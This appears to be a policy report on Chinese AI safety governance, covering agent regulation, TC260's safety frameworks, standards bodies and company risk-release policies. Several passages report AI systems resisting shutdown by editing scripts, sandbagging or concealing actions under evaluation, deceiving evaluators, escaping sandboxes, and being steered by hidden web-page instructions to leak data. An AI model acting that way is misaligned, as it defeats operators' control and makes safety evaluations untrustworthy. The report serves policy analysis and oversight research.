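AI agents became urgent for officials in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly in China. The industry ministry issued a warning about it through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security followed with a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which got more than a million views on one social network. Thirteen companies had signed agent safety commitments through the AIIA in early February, according to Concordia AI, slightly before most of the official response.

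On 8 May the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state's economic planner) and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on agents. The Indian newspaper The Tribune (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that the policy identifies "operational loss of control" as a security risk and directs developers to get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it. Under the policy, users should know which decisions an agent makes autonomously and should keep the final say.

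These measures are less dramatic than the phrase suggests. A fair example of what they are meant to catch is an agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a customer's files. A developer could take all of them without considering whether a model might deliberately resist its operators, although being able to block an agent would also be useful in that case.

The May document is a set of "implementation opinions", a form that ministries use to direct policy. Such documents don't usually set their own penalties, so their effect depends on the regulations and standards that follow. Ma Aiping (马爱平), in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, describes one set of standards that has already come out, eight national documents on how agents identify, find and communicate with one another. Their GB/Z prefix marks them as technical guidance, so they are voluntary too.

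In July 2026 the Standardization Administration ordered work on a mandatory standard, "Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications", the first of 29 mandatory standards listed in its notice (国家标准委, 2026). People's Posts and Telecommunications News, an industry newspaper, reported on 28 July that the CAC would oversee the standard. The state-owned operator China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT are leading the drafting. The standard will cover agents offered to the public and turn general red lines into testable technical requirements. Regulators could use it to decide which agents may enter the market.

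In September, The Tribune described the standard as still being drafted. The notice requires public comment and technical review, and no company has to comply until the final text takes effect. A separate TC260 practice guide on the security of interactions between agents was open for comment from 29 July to 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on Network Security Standard Practice*. The guide would be voluntary even in its final form.

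### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. None of the three versions is binding, but they are the best public record of which dangers Chinese officials take seriously, and that list has changed quickly.

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on 9 September 2024. The framework treated loss of control as a future risk. According to The Tribune, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out AI acquiring outside resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. TC260 was also concerned that a flaw in an open foundation model passes to everything developers build on it.

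TC260 published version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. In the updated scenario, the AI makes a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it starts gathering resources. TC260 also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control", which an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked to threats to human survival. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, highlights the more refined list of risks and the new principles for grading them.

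TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) in Jinan on 14 September 2026, according to the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026), and the CAC has posted it on its website. The framework describes evasion of oversight as already happening and lists it among the safety risks of models themselves, in the same section as hallucination. A model pursuing a goal may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, get round protections, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

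A boxed passage describes cases that TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes models harder to control and interrupt, and makes safety evaluations less reliable. Less reliable evaluations weaken the start-up's own assessment, since a good score means less if the model can detect when it is being tested.

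In Version 3.0, TC260 also warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers cannot repair every copy at once. It criticises closed models as well, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders struggle to audit them. It does not conclude that developers should withhold model weights.

The framework includes some risks that a Western reader would not understand as safety issues. For example, TC260 counts export controls by "individual countries" as a supply-chain risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, notes that the framework also lists cognitive warfare and threats to ideological security. A company that says it follows the framework may be referring to any of these parts.

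Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory but is a benchmark regulators may follow, as reported in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The foreign ministry likewise spoke of recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

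Standards can give the framework force. In January 2025 TC260 published a plan for standards to put version 1.0 into practice, and in March 2026 it set up an AI safety working group, WG9. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the annual updates also keep the CAC influential in AI policy. But standards take time to write, and the testing behind them is incomplete. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from China National Radio's website, 央广网, cites Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, as saying that China urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. Another official in the report described an intended system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If that system becomes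 compulsory, companies will have to let outsiders check their work.

### Companies help write the standards

The companies that these documents address often have a hand in drafting them:

| Document | Date | Companies among the drafters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice guide on the safety of AI applications | January 2026 (draft) | Volcano Engine, Kuaishou, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi, Ant | Guidance |
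| Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 | May 2026 | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei | Guidance |
| Agent interconnection documents, GB/Z 185-2026 | 2026 | Huawei, Inspur | Guidance |
| Basic Requirements for the Safety of Agent Applications | Ordered July 2026 | China Mobile, as a lead drafter | Mandatory once in force |

The first row comes from the list of drafters in TC260's consultation draft. The list also includes state laboratories, two large banks and several ministries' data centres. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that Alibaba and Tencent helped to found, describes the May guidelines as a "principle-based and reference technical document". The guidelines call for human control and ways to intervene at key stages of an AI application. Companies also helped with the governance framework. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin,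 2025) mentions "leading enterprises" among those who worked on version 2.0, and TC260 says industry companies worked on version 3.0.

Standards committees have good reason to include people from AI companies. Engineers at DeepSeek, for example, know how their model behaves when someone fine-tunes it and which tests are practical to run before every release. A committee without such people could easily write a standard that no one can measure compliance with. Asia Society found that the agencies with authority over AI tend to lack specialists.

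The companies can also benefit from helping to draft these documents. Ma reports that Inspur, which sells business software, said its participation had turned its experience of designing agents into clauses of the interconnection standards. Inspur was among the first companies approved to pilot the protocol. A firm whose product already matches the standard has less to change than its competitors. The May guidelines also encourage an open-source ecosystem, which suits DeepSeek and Alibaba. But Chinese policy favoured open models anyway, and a list of drafters doesn't show who proposed which sentence.

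Some evidence points the other way. Employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek co-wrote an article in *Science* with the lead drafters of both scholarly proposals for an AI law. Concordia AI reports that they wanted simpler regulation, but also "a more cautious approach" to frontier models and better evidence from developers that their safety measures work. WG9's leaders come from outside the companies. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, runs the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, and its four vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT and institutes concerned with policing and information security.

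Companies probably do more good than harm when they help draft test methods. But they are poor judges of how much risk is too much, because a strict limit could stop them from releasing a product. A company's name among the drafters is therefore evidence of its expertise and access, but little evidence of how it treats its own models.

### Whether capability triggers any duty

SemiAnalysis has argued that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and the start-up's case supports this. It had to file because it was opening a service to the public, and it had to label its output because the service generated content. Its duties would have been the same if its chatbot had been much weaker, or if it had trained a model that outperformed every rival at hacking.

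The duties fall on the company providing the service, but the content tests do examine the model's own answers. Regulators could also ask for more without a new law. Ng suggested in 2024 that if they became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to include tests for that risk in the self-assessment. The process for this already exists, but it would cover only models being prepared for public launch in China.

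TC260's guidance proposes grading an AI system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. According to OhmyNews, version 3.0 has five risk levels. A regulator could turn such a scale into thresholds, but for now a company that places its own model at the highest level has no legal duty to withhold it for that reason.

### Weights published abroad

If the start-up skipped the Chinese launch and uploaded its weights to an American repository, the Interim Measures would not require it to file or assess anything, because they apply only to services for the public in mainland China. The *Science* article likewise describes Chinese regulation as exempting scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. General laws on data, state secrets and exports would still apply to the company, but they are not tests of whether the model is dangerous.

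If a second Chinese company then builds a public chatbot on those weights, it must comply with the measures. The CAC cannot enforce them against a criminal group abroad that removes the model's safeguards. Two scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have warned that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open models or track their spread. Concordia AI reports that they see no urgent need for regulation yet, but want a permanent assessment centre and stricter treatment of the most capable models.

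Because of this gap, a company deserves more credit for caution with weights than for caution with an API. DeepSeek's committee approval for releasing the weights of its stronger models and Zhipu's decision to delay releasing GLM-5.4's weights go beyond anything in the Interim Measures. The companies may have acted under private pressure from officials, which outsiders could not see, but no published rule required these steps.

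### Models that never leave the company

Article 2 of the Interim Measures also excludes companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A developer could therefore use its most capable model for months to write code, run experiments or help train the next model without filing it.

Some of the behaviour that worries TC260 can happen at this stage, since a model may break out of a test environment before any customer has used it. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and attack real systems outside, according to The Tribune. If that happened at a Chinese company, the law on hacking and the duty to report incidents could apply, but only after the damage was done. The mandatory agent standard, as currently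 planned, would not close this gap, because it covers agents offered to the public but not those that work only for their developer.

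## How the companies take part in China's governance bodies and diplomacy

Besides helping to draft standards, China's AI companies deal with the state through pledge schemes, research networks and an annual conference in Shanghai. The organisations that run these have expertise and connections but little formal power over the companies. Within these organisations, the people who speak most openly about catastrophic risk are mainly professors, institute directors and former officials.

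| Body | What it is | Dealings with the companies | Power over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Network of research institutions | Released the revised pledge of July 2025 | None known |
| AIIA | Semi-official industry body | Gathers signatures on pledges | None beyond the pledges |
| CAICT | Institute under the industry ministry | Collects reports on the pledges; runs tests that companies can join | None of its own; advises on policy |
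| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Tests its own and other developers' models | No known right to demand a model before release |
| Concordia AI | Research group in Beijing and Singapore | Brings companies, scientists and officials together; tests models | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Intergovernmental body founded in July 2026 | May open foreign markets to them | None known |

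### CnAISDA

CnAISDA first appeared in public in February 2025, at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Britain and the United States had announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several well-connected Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role. By setting up CnAISDA as a network, China avoided having to pick one of them.

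CnAISDA's members are universities such as Tsinghua, state-backed research centres such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and institutes under the industry ministry. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are members, as is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had previously done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or advocate industrial development among members that mostly study safety. They do not mention AI companies as members, so a developer such as DeepSeek apparently deals with CnAISDA as a non-member.

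The people behind CnAISDA had been worried about AI for years:

- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs a security research centre at Tsinghua. She introduced CnAISDA to foreign audiences as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, although its website does not mention her.
- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. He told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
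- Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. In 2021 he chaired the advisory body that published ethical norms requiring AI to stay under human control.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 international statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

Their record suggests that the network is more than a diplomatic invention, but the government may have had other reasons for supporting it. Singer and colleagues think the government mainly wanted a place in international discussions. Fu's view of open-weight models also suits Chinese developers. She conceded that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find.

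In June 2025, CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order.

At the Paris launch, CnAISDA circulated a list of proposals for international cooperation. In the English version, it urged scientists and governments to set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten humanity. The Chinese version referred only to giving early warning about such systems, without the word "thresholds". A foreign reader could therefore see the proposal as closer to the Seoul commitments than a Chinese reader would.

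Singer and colleagues found no testing role for CnAISDA itself in June 2025, and this does not seem to have changed. In July 2025, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission confirmed publicly for the first time that the network had government support, but did not announce a testing role. A year later, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) still described CnAISDA as a network. In that report, Triolo found that testing had grown at other institutions, including some CnAISDA members.

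### AIIA and CAICT

The AIIA collects companies' signatures to the Chinese AI Safety Commitments, and CAICT follows up. In July 2025, the two opened a website about the commitments that listed five more signatories, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, none of which is among the leading model developers.

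Concordia AI says the five joined the original 17 companies, which include DeepSeek. This is evidence against the claim that DeepSeek had dropped out of the scheme that month.

The website also summarises 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments. CAICT had been collecting these practices since March. Concordia AI found the summaries fairly generic and of little help in judging any one company. A reader could not learn from them whether Tencent, for example, had ever delayed a model because of a bad test result.

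CAICT promotes the pledge, but its head, Yu Xiaohui, has warned of dangers that the revised text does not mention. At the session where CnAISDA released that text, Yu said people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

CAICT also runs safety assessments. It invited companies to register for the 2026 round, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. Companies can therefore choose whether to take part, so readers may learn little from the results about those that don't.

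### Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory

Concordia AI has no official authority, but it can bring together people who would otherwise rarely meet. It reports that its forum at the 2024 conference in Shanghai included former Baidu president Zhang Ya-Qin, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen and Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In 2025 it helped host a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, with participants from industry, universities and international organisations.

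In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Such visits let American developers hear about Chinese safety work without waiting for talks between the two governments.

Much of what readers of English know about AI safety in China comes from Concordia AI, which helps to organise some of the events it covers. It has an interest in showing that Chinese safety work deserves attention, but its findings are not always flattering. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times, cites two figures from Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China (2026)*, published on 14 July. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April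 2026, but only five of ten leading developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. More research in China therefore does not necessarily mean that the companies are more open about their own models.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has technical resources that Concordia AI lacks. It trains large models, including the InternLM family, and runs OpenCompass, a platform that compares Chinese and foreign models on hundreds of tests. In 2025 the two organisations published a risk-management framework that any developer could adopt. Zhou also chairs TC260's AI safety working group, which gives the laboratory a way to bring its methods into national standards.

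Triolo considers the laboratory China's closest equivalent to an engineering-focused evaluation body, but he points out a conflict of interest, since it has commercial operations and develops models that compete with those it might assess. He found little public evidence that it can demand models from Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Baidu before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' decisions. If one of those companies refused to hand over an unreleased model, the laboratory would probably have to wait for the public version.

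### The 2025 World AI Conference

The World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai every July, brings together these bodies, the companies and senior officials. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranking leader, opened the 2025 conference. CnAISDA hosted a plenary session on development and safety, the first time the conference had given safety such prominence.

The main document was the Global AI Governance Action Plan, with 13 proposals for international cooperation. Several would affect developers if governments carried them out:

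- Countries would share testing platforms and recognise one another's safety tests.
- They would exchange information about threats.
- Open-source communities would get technical safety guidelines and a compliance system.

Mutual recognition would let a company like Alibaba test a model once and use the result in several countries. But the organisers issued the plan in the conference's name, and Concordia AI could not identify any government body responsible for it. The plan did not require any company to change anything.

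Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun, signed a stronger statement, the "Shanghai Consensus", along with Bengio, Yao, Xue and Fu. It came out of a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Shanghai just before the conference, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that Yao helps to convene. The signatories said that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' efforts to control them, and showed a tendency to do so. They called for safety assurances from frontier developers and for global red lines that others could verify.

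Zhu's signature is notable because StepFun was not among the first companies to sign even the milder Chinese AI Safety Commitments. But the signature is a weak basis for judging StepFun, because a founder can endorse a scientific statement without changing how the company releases its models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

At the 2025 conference, Li also proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at that autumn's summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Little visible progress followed until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa among the members, but no major Western democracy.

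WAICO's founding agreement commits it to making AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Kenyan state broadcaster KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The practical offers around its launch were mainly about development. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Neither account describes a role for WAICO in testing models or supervising companies. After the conference, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society was still waiting for WAICO's first substantive work programme.

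The companies may benefit from WAICO as suppliers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, calls it a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI technology. Kazakhstan shows how this could work. Colville (2026) reports in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* that the two companies built a national AI model for the country. Kazakhstan later became a founding member of WAICO. The companies' business was clearly aligned with Chinese diplomacy, though the order of events does not show that the contract influenced Kazakhstan's decision.

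Geopolitechs had expected the new organisation, WAICO, to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That seems unlikely while WAICO concentrates on training and development. WAICO's members are governments, and CnAISDA's researchers are better placed to discuss test results with a foreign safety institute.

### Xi Jinping at the 2026 conference

*China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) reports that Xi gave the opening speech on 17 July 2026, his first in-person appearance at the conference. He called for new laws, systems to monitor risks, and emergency plans. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina that the speech contains his first known reference to loss of control specifically in connection with AI. She adds that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control,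 and that it was unclear whether Xi meant models that pursue their own goals.

Specialists who attended the conference formed different impressions. Triolo thought that Xi's comments on safety were groundbreaking and that China's safety community now deserved to be taken seriously. Graylin heard from people close to the regulators that safety still mainly meant security and control of information. He also found that the leading developers generally treated safety as compliance with rules, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Both could be right, because Triolo was mainly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing regulators and companies.

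The developers used the conference mainly to present products. Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in a release that DigiChina's editors called "seemingly coordinated". Visitors to Moonshot's stand could win free use of its models by following the company on social media. Huawei showed a computing system with 8,192 AI chips. These accounts mention no new safety promise from a developer.

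On 19 July, two days after Xi endorsed "open source and openness", Alibaba said that its Qwen-3.8 model would be open, although it had kept Qwen-3.7 closed. *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out that Xi's phrase is an official slogan from 2017 and means more than releasing model weights. Alibaba may have wanted to show support for Xi's message, but it also had commercial reasons to match its rivals. Heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models and that Alibaba had kept Qwen-3.7 closed for business reasons.

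### The official line in autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called on American AI companies to slow frontier development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. Chinese state media treated the proposal as an attempt to hold China back. China Daily called it a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", CNA reports. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". CNA quotes no Chinese developer on the proposal.

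Chinese officials treated the danger as real. TC260 warned about loss of control in its third safety framework, which was published on 14 September, the same day as the China Daily editorial. Another Chinese warning, issued in November, was that advanced models were showing signs of escaping human control.

Schaefer offers a plausible explanation in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She says Beijing takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that China's own progress is the problem. A slowdown agreed by the current leaders in AI would leave them ahead, so China has a reason to oppose it even if its officials share some of Amodei's fears. The official position also makes it awkward for the companies to support a pause in public.

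China has not adopted Amodei's other main idea, independent monitors inside AI companies. CNA reports that, beyond its rules and standards, China relies on outside testing. A monitor inside the company might notice dangerous behaviour during training that an outside tester who sees only the finished model could miss.

### The US-China AI dialogue

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, with little result. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes this partly to the choice of delegates. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls lifted.

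The talks then stopped for two years. When President Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

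After Xi visited Washington in September, the American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement referred to a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. Trivium China Podcast said the dialogue would begin in November.

*AI Safety in China #23* reported that China chaired APEC in 2026 and that its leaders had put AI on the agenda a year earlier. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, reports described a plan for China and the United States to share methods of evaluating AI models. The published summit statements did not mention it. The two sides may still have discussed the idea privately, but they have made no public commitment that they can be judged by.

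Even a modest exchange of test methods would be politically difficult. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another way to contain the country's technological rise, The Korea Times reports. American officials worry that China will use the talks to obtain better chips. The developers on both sides have most of the practical knowledge needed for such an exchange, so a Chinese delegation made up only of diplomats would have trouble explaining, for example, how DeepSeek tests a model before releasing its weights.

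### Do the companies shape policy or lend their names?

The companies have access to policymakers. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met both Li Qiang and Xi. In 2026, officials met major technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to Reuters and Financial Times reports that Graylin cites.

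Policy on open-weight models has so far suited most of these companies. Xi backed openness in July, and in late October Concordia AI wrote that China's new AI export controls did not mean the end of open weights. The government had its own reasons to support open models, so this may not be the result of lobbying. Schaefer thinks the popularity of Chinese open models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. Without a record of what the companies said in those meetings, it is hard to tell how much they influenced a policy the government already favoured.

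Other evidence suggests that the state sets the terms. China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's plans for AI as a source of national strength severely constrain individual companies and scientists. Zhipu, for example, published a list of software vulnerabilities found by its GLM-5.3 model and said the list included only those already public. It later removed the list from its website and said it would publish future findings through state databases, according to Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. Outsiders could no longer see directly what the model could do, even though Zhipu had been willing to show them.

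Ownership may make it even harder to tell from a company's signature why it supports an official initiative. Graylin describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned, although its founder still holds most of the company. A partly state-owned firm might sign out of conviction, commercial interest or deference to a shareholder.

Similar doubts apply to the scientists. Colville notes that Xue and Zeng both promoted Party-approved channels for international cooperation in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. But both had warned about AI risks long before those channels existed, and they may have to use official language to be heard. Singer and colleagues credit these experts, rather than the developers, with bringing foreign ideas about catastrophic risk into Chinese policy.

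The companies probably have real influence over technical details and over policies that affect their business, such as openness. There is much less evidence that they have pushed the government towards stricter limits on dangerous models. The best evidence of such pressure is the *Science* article that employees of Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to write, because the caution it urged could cost their employers money. Signing a state-backed pledge or having a stand at the Shanghai conference is far weaker evidence of caution, since taking part requires little of a company and staying away could offend the government.

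## How a written framework decides whether a model is released

An outsider can read a safety framework as instructions to test the model for certain dangers, compare the results with a threshold, and take certain steps if they exceed it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers differ in where they put the thresholds, how often they test, and how much room they leave between a worrying result and an unacceptable one. Those details determine whether a framework could ever stop a release.

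Two Chinese texts are detailed enough to read in this way. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote one for any developer to adopt, and DeepSeek wrote the other for its own releases. The Shanghai text defines thresholds by the harm a model could make possible, while DeepSeek first compares its model with those other companies have already released.

### The Shanghai framework

AI Frontiers reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework during the 2025 World AI Conference. A second version followed in July 2026. The framework sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines that warn when a model is getting close to a red line.

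The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper on keeping safety in step with capability. The paper proposed only basic testing for models below the line and much stricter checks for those above it. The early warning is useful because a developer that waited for the red line could miss it through a small measurement error or cross it in a single training run.

Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Staff of Concordia AI and Zhipu wrote that paper, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, as a companion to version 2.0 for open-weight models.

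The procedure has six stages. Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help someone grow and spread a dangerous pathogen:

1. Identification: the developer describes the threat, including who might attack, what skills they would have and which step the model would help with.
2. Thresholds: it sets red and yellow lines. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes a biological red line from the first version, "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents".
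3. Analysis: it tests the model, for example on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and on LAB-Bench, which covers research skills such as reading laboratory protocols.
4. Evaluation: it places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Mitigation: for a model in the yellow zone, it might verify users' identities, filter requests and answers, and monitor how customers use the model. It then assesses the remaining risk again.
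6. Governance: committees and review boards check that staff have followed the procedure.

The developer decides a model's zone using its test scores and three other considerations. The first two are the deployment environment (where people will use the model) and the threat source (who or what could cause harm). A model that runs only inside a hospital's network is less dangerous than the same model on a public website. The third is the enabling capability, the ability that makes the harm possible. Here the developer looks for bottlenecks. If an amateur can already find a pathogen's description in a library but cannot get the laboratory work to succeed, a model that can troubleshoot experiments is more worrying than one that only provides facts.

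The zone then determines what the developer may do:

| Zone | Model on the developer's servers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with monitoring | Full release |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and authorisation | Staged or restricted release, or API access while the developer evaluates a release of the weights |
| Red | Restrictions on development or deployment | No release unless a re-evaluation allows it |

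### What the first evaluations found

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied the procedure to recent Chinese and foreign models, testing them for seven dangers: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, because they were effective at changing people's minds. Most were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said that firmer claims would require more detailed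 study of the threats.

The biological result shows how hard it is to apply a threshold based on real harm. A multiple-choice test can show that a model has dangerous knowledge, but not whether a novice using the model would succeed in real experiments. The laboratory's uncertainty is therefore more believable than a confident green rating would have been.

The green ratings for cyber offence are also old, since they describe the models of mid-2025. By August 2026, Concordia AI's monitoring platform showed several models crossing a key threshold, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. The laboratory has kept testing, and its safety site, AI45Lab, lists a later report, F1.5, with findings and recommendations for deployment.

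The framework and its open-weight companion are both voluntary. Tse and colleagues address their recommendations to developers in general, so Zhipu's part in writing them does not commit the company to following them when it releases its own models.

### Adapting the thresholds to open weights

The usual measures for a yellow-zone model stop working when a developer releases the weights, so Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set misuse thresholds at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones.

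They also want developers to test what a capable attacker could make the model do by training it further, rather than how it behaves on release. This matters because attackers can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples, which they can ask the model itself to write.

The companion text also considers a fourth factor, society's resilience. A model that finds software flaws is less dangerous where companies fix their software quickly, so the same model could be above the threshold one year and below it the next. These thresholds therefore change with society's defences rather than with competitors' products.

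The companion's list of risks that open release makes worse does not include loss of control or systemic risks. Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that open release worsens either risk, and say they will add them if such evidence appears. DeepSeek does include loss of control in its policy.

### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

DeepSeek was testing for severe risks well before it published a policy. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* cited a person familiar with the matter who said the company had run such evaluations internally. DeepSeek had not announced the results.

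The new document is a 12-page summary of DeepSeek's policy on systemic risks. The policy applies to weight releases and to DeepSeek's website and API, and it covers the four risks named earlier: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Cheng Qian (程茜, 2026) describes the document in detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

DeepSeek probably drew on the companion text by Concordia AI and Zhipu, which appeared a month earlier. Both documents list almost the same benefits of open weights in the same order: faster research, economic innovation, transparency, local control of data, and adaptable defences that reduce dependence on any single point of failure. DeepSeek had also hired Concordia AI to evaluate its V4 Pro model. However, DeepSeek chose to set thresholds differently.

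For each risk, DeepSeek's evaluators answer three questions:

1. What is the model able to do?
2. Does it tend to do it?
3. Can the safeguards available in that channel bring the risk down to an acceptable level?

To assess the risk of cyberattacks, for example, evaluators might first check whether the model can break into a test network. They would then check whether it does so when a stranger asks or without being asked, and finally whether filters stop it. They can count a filter on DeepSeek's servers as a safeguard for the website, but not for downloadable weights.

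DeepSeek then assigns a level by comparing the model with a reference set of open-weight models and another of frontier models. The conditions in the table come from Cheng and IT Home.

| Level | Model's position | Website or API | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | May launch | May release |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and committee approval | The same, plus a test without external guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
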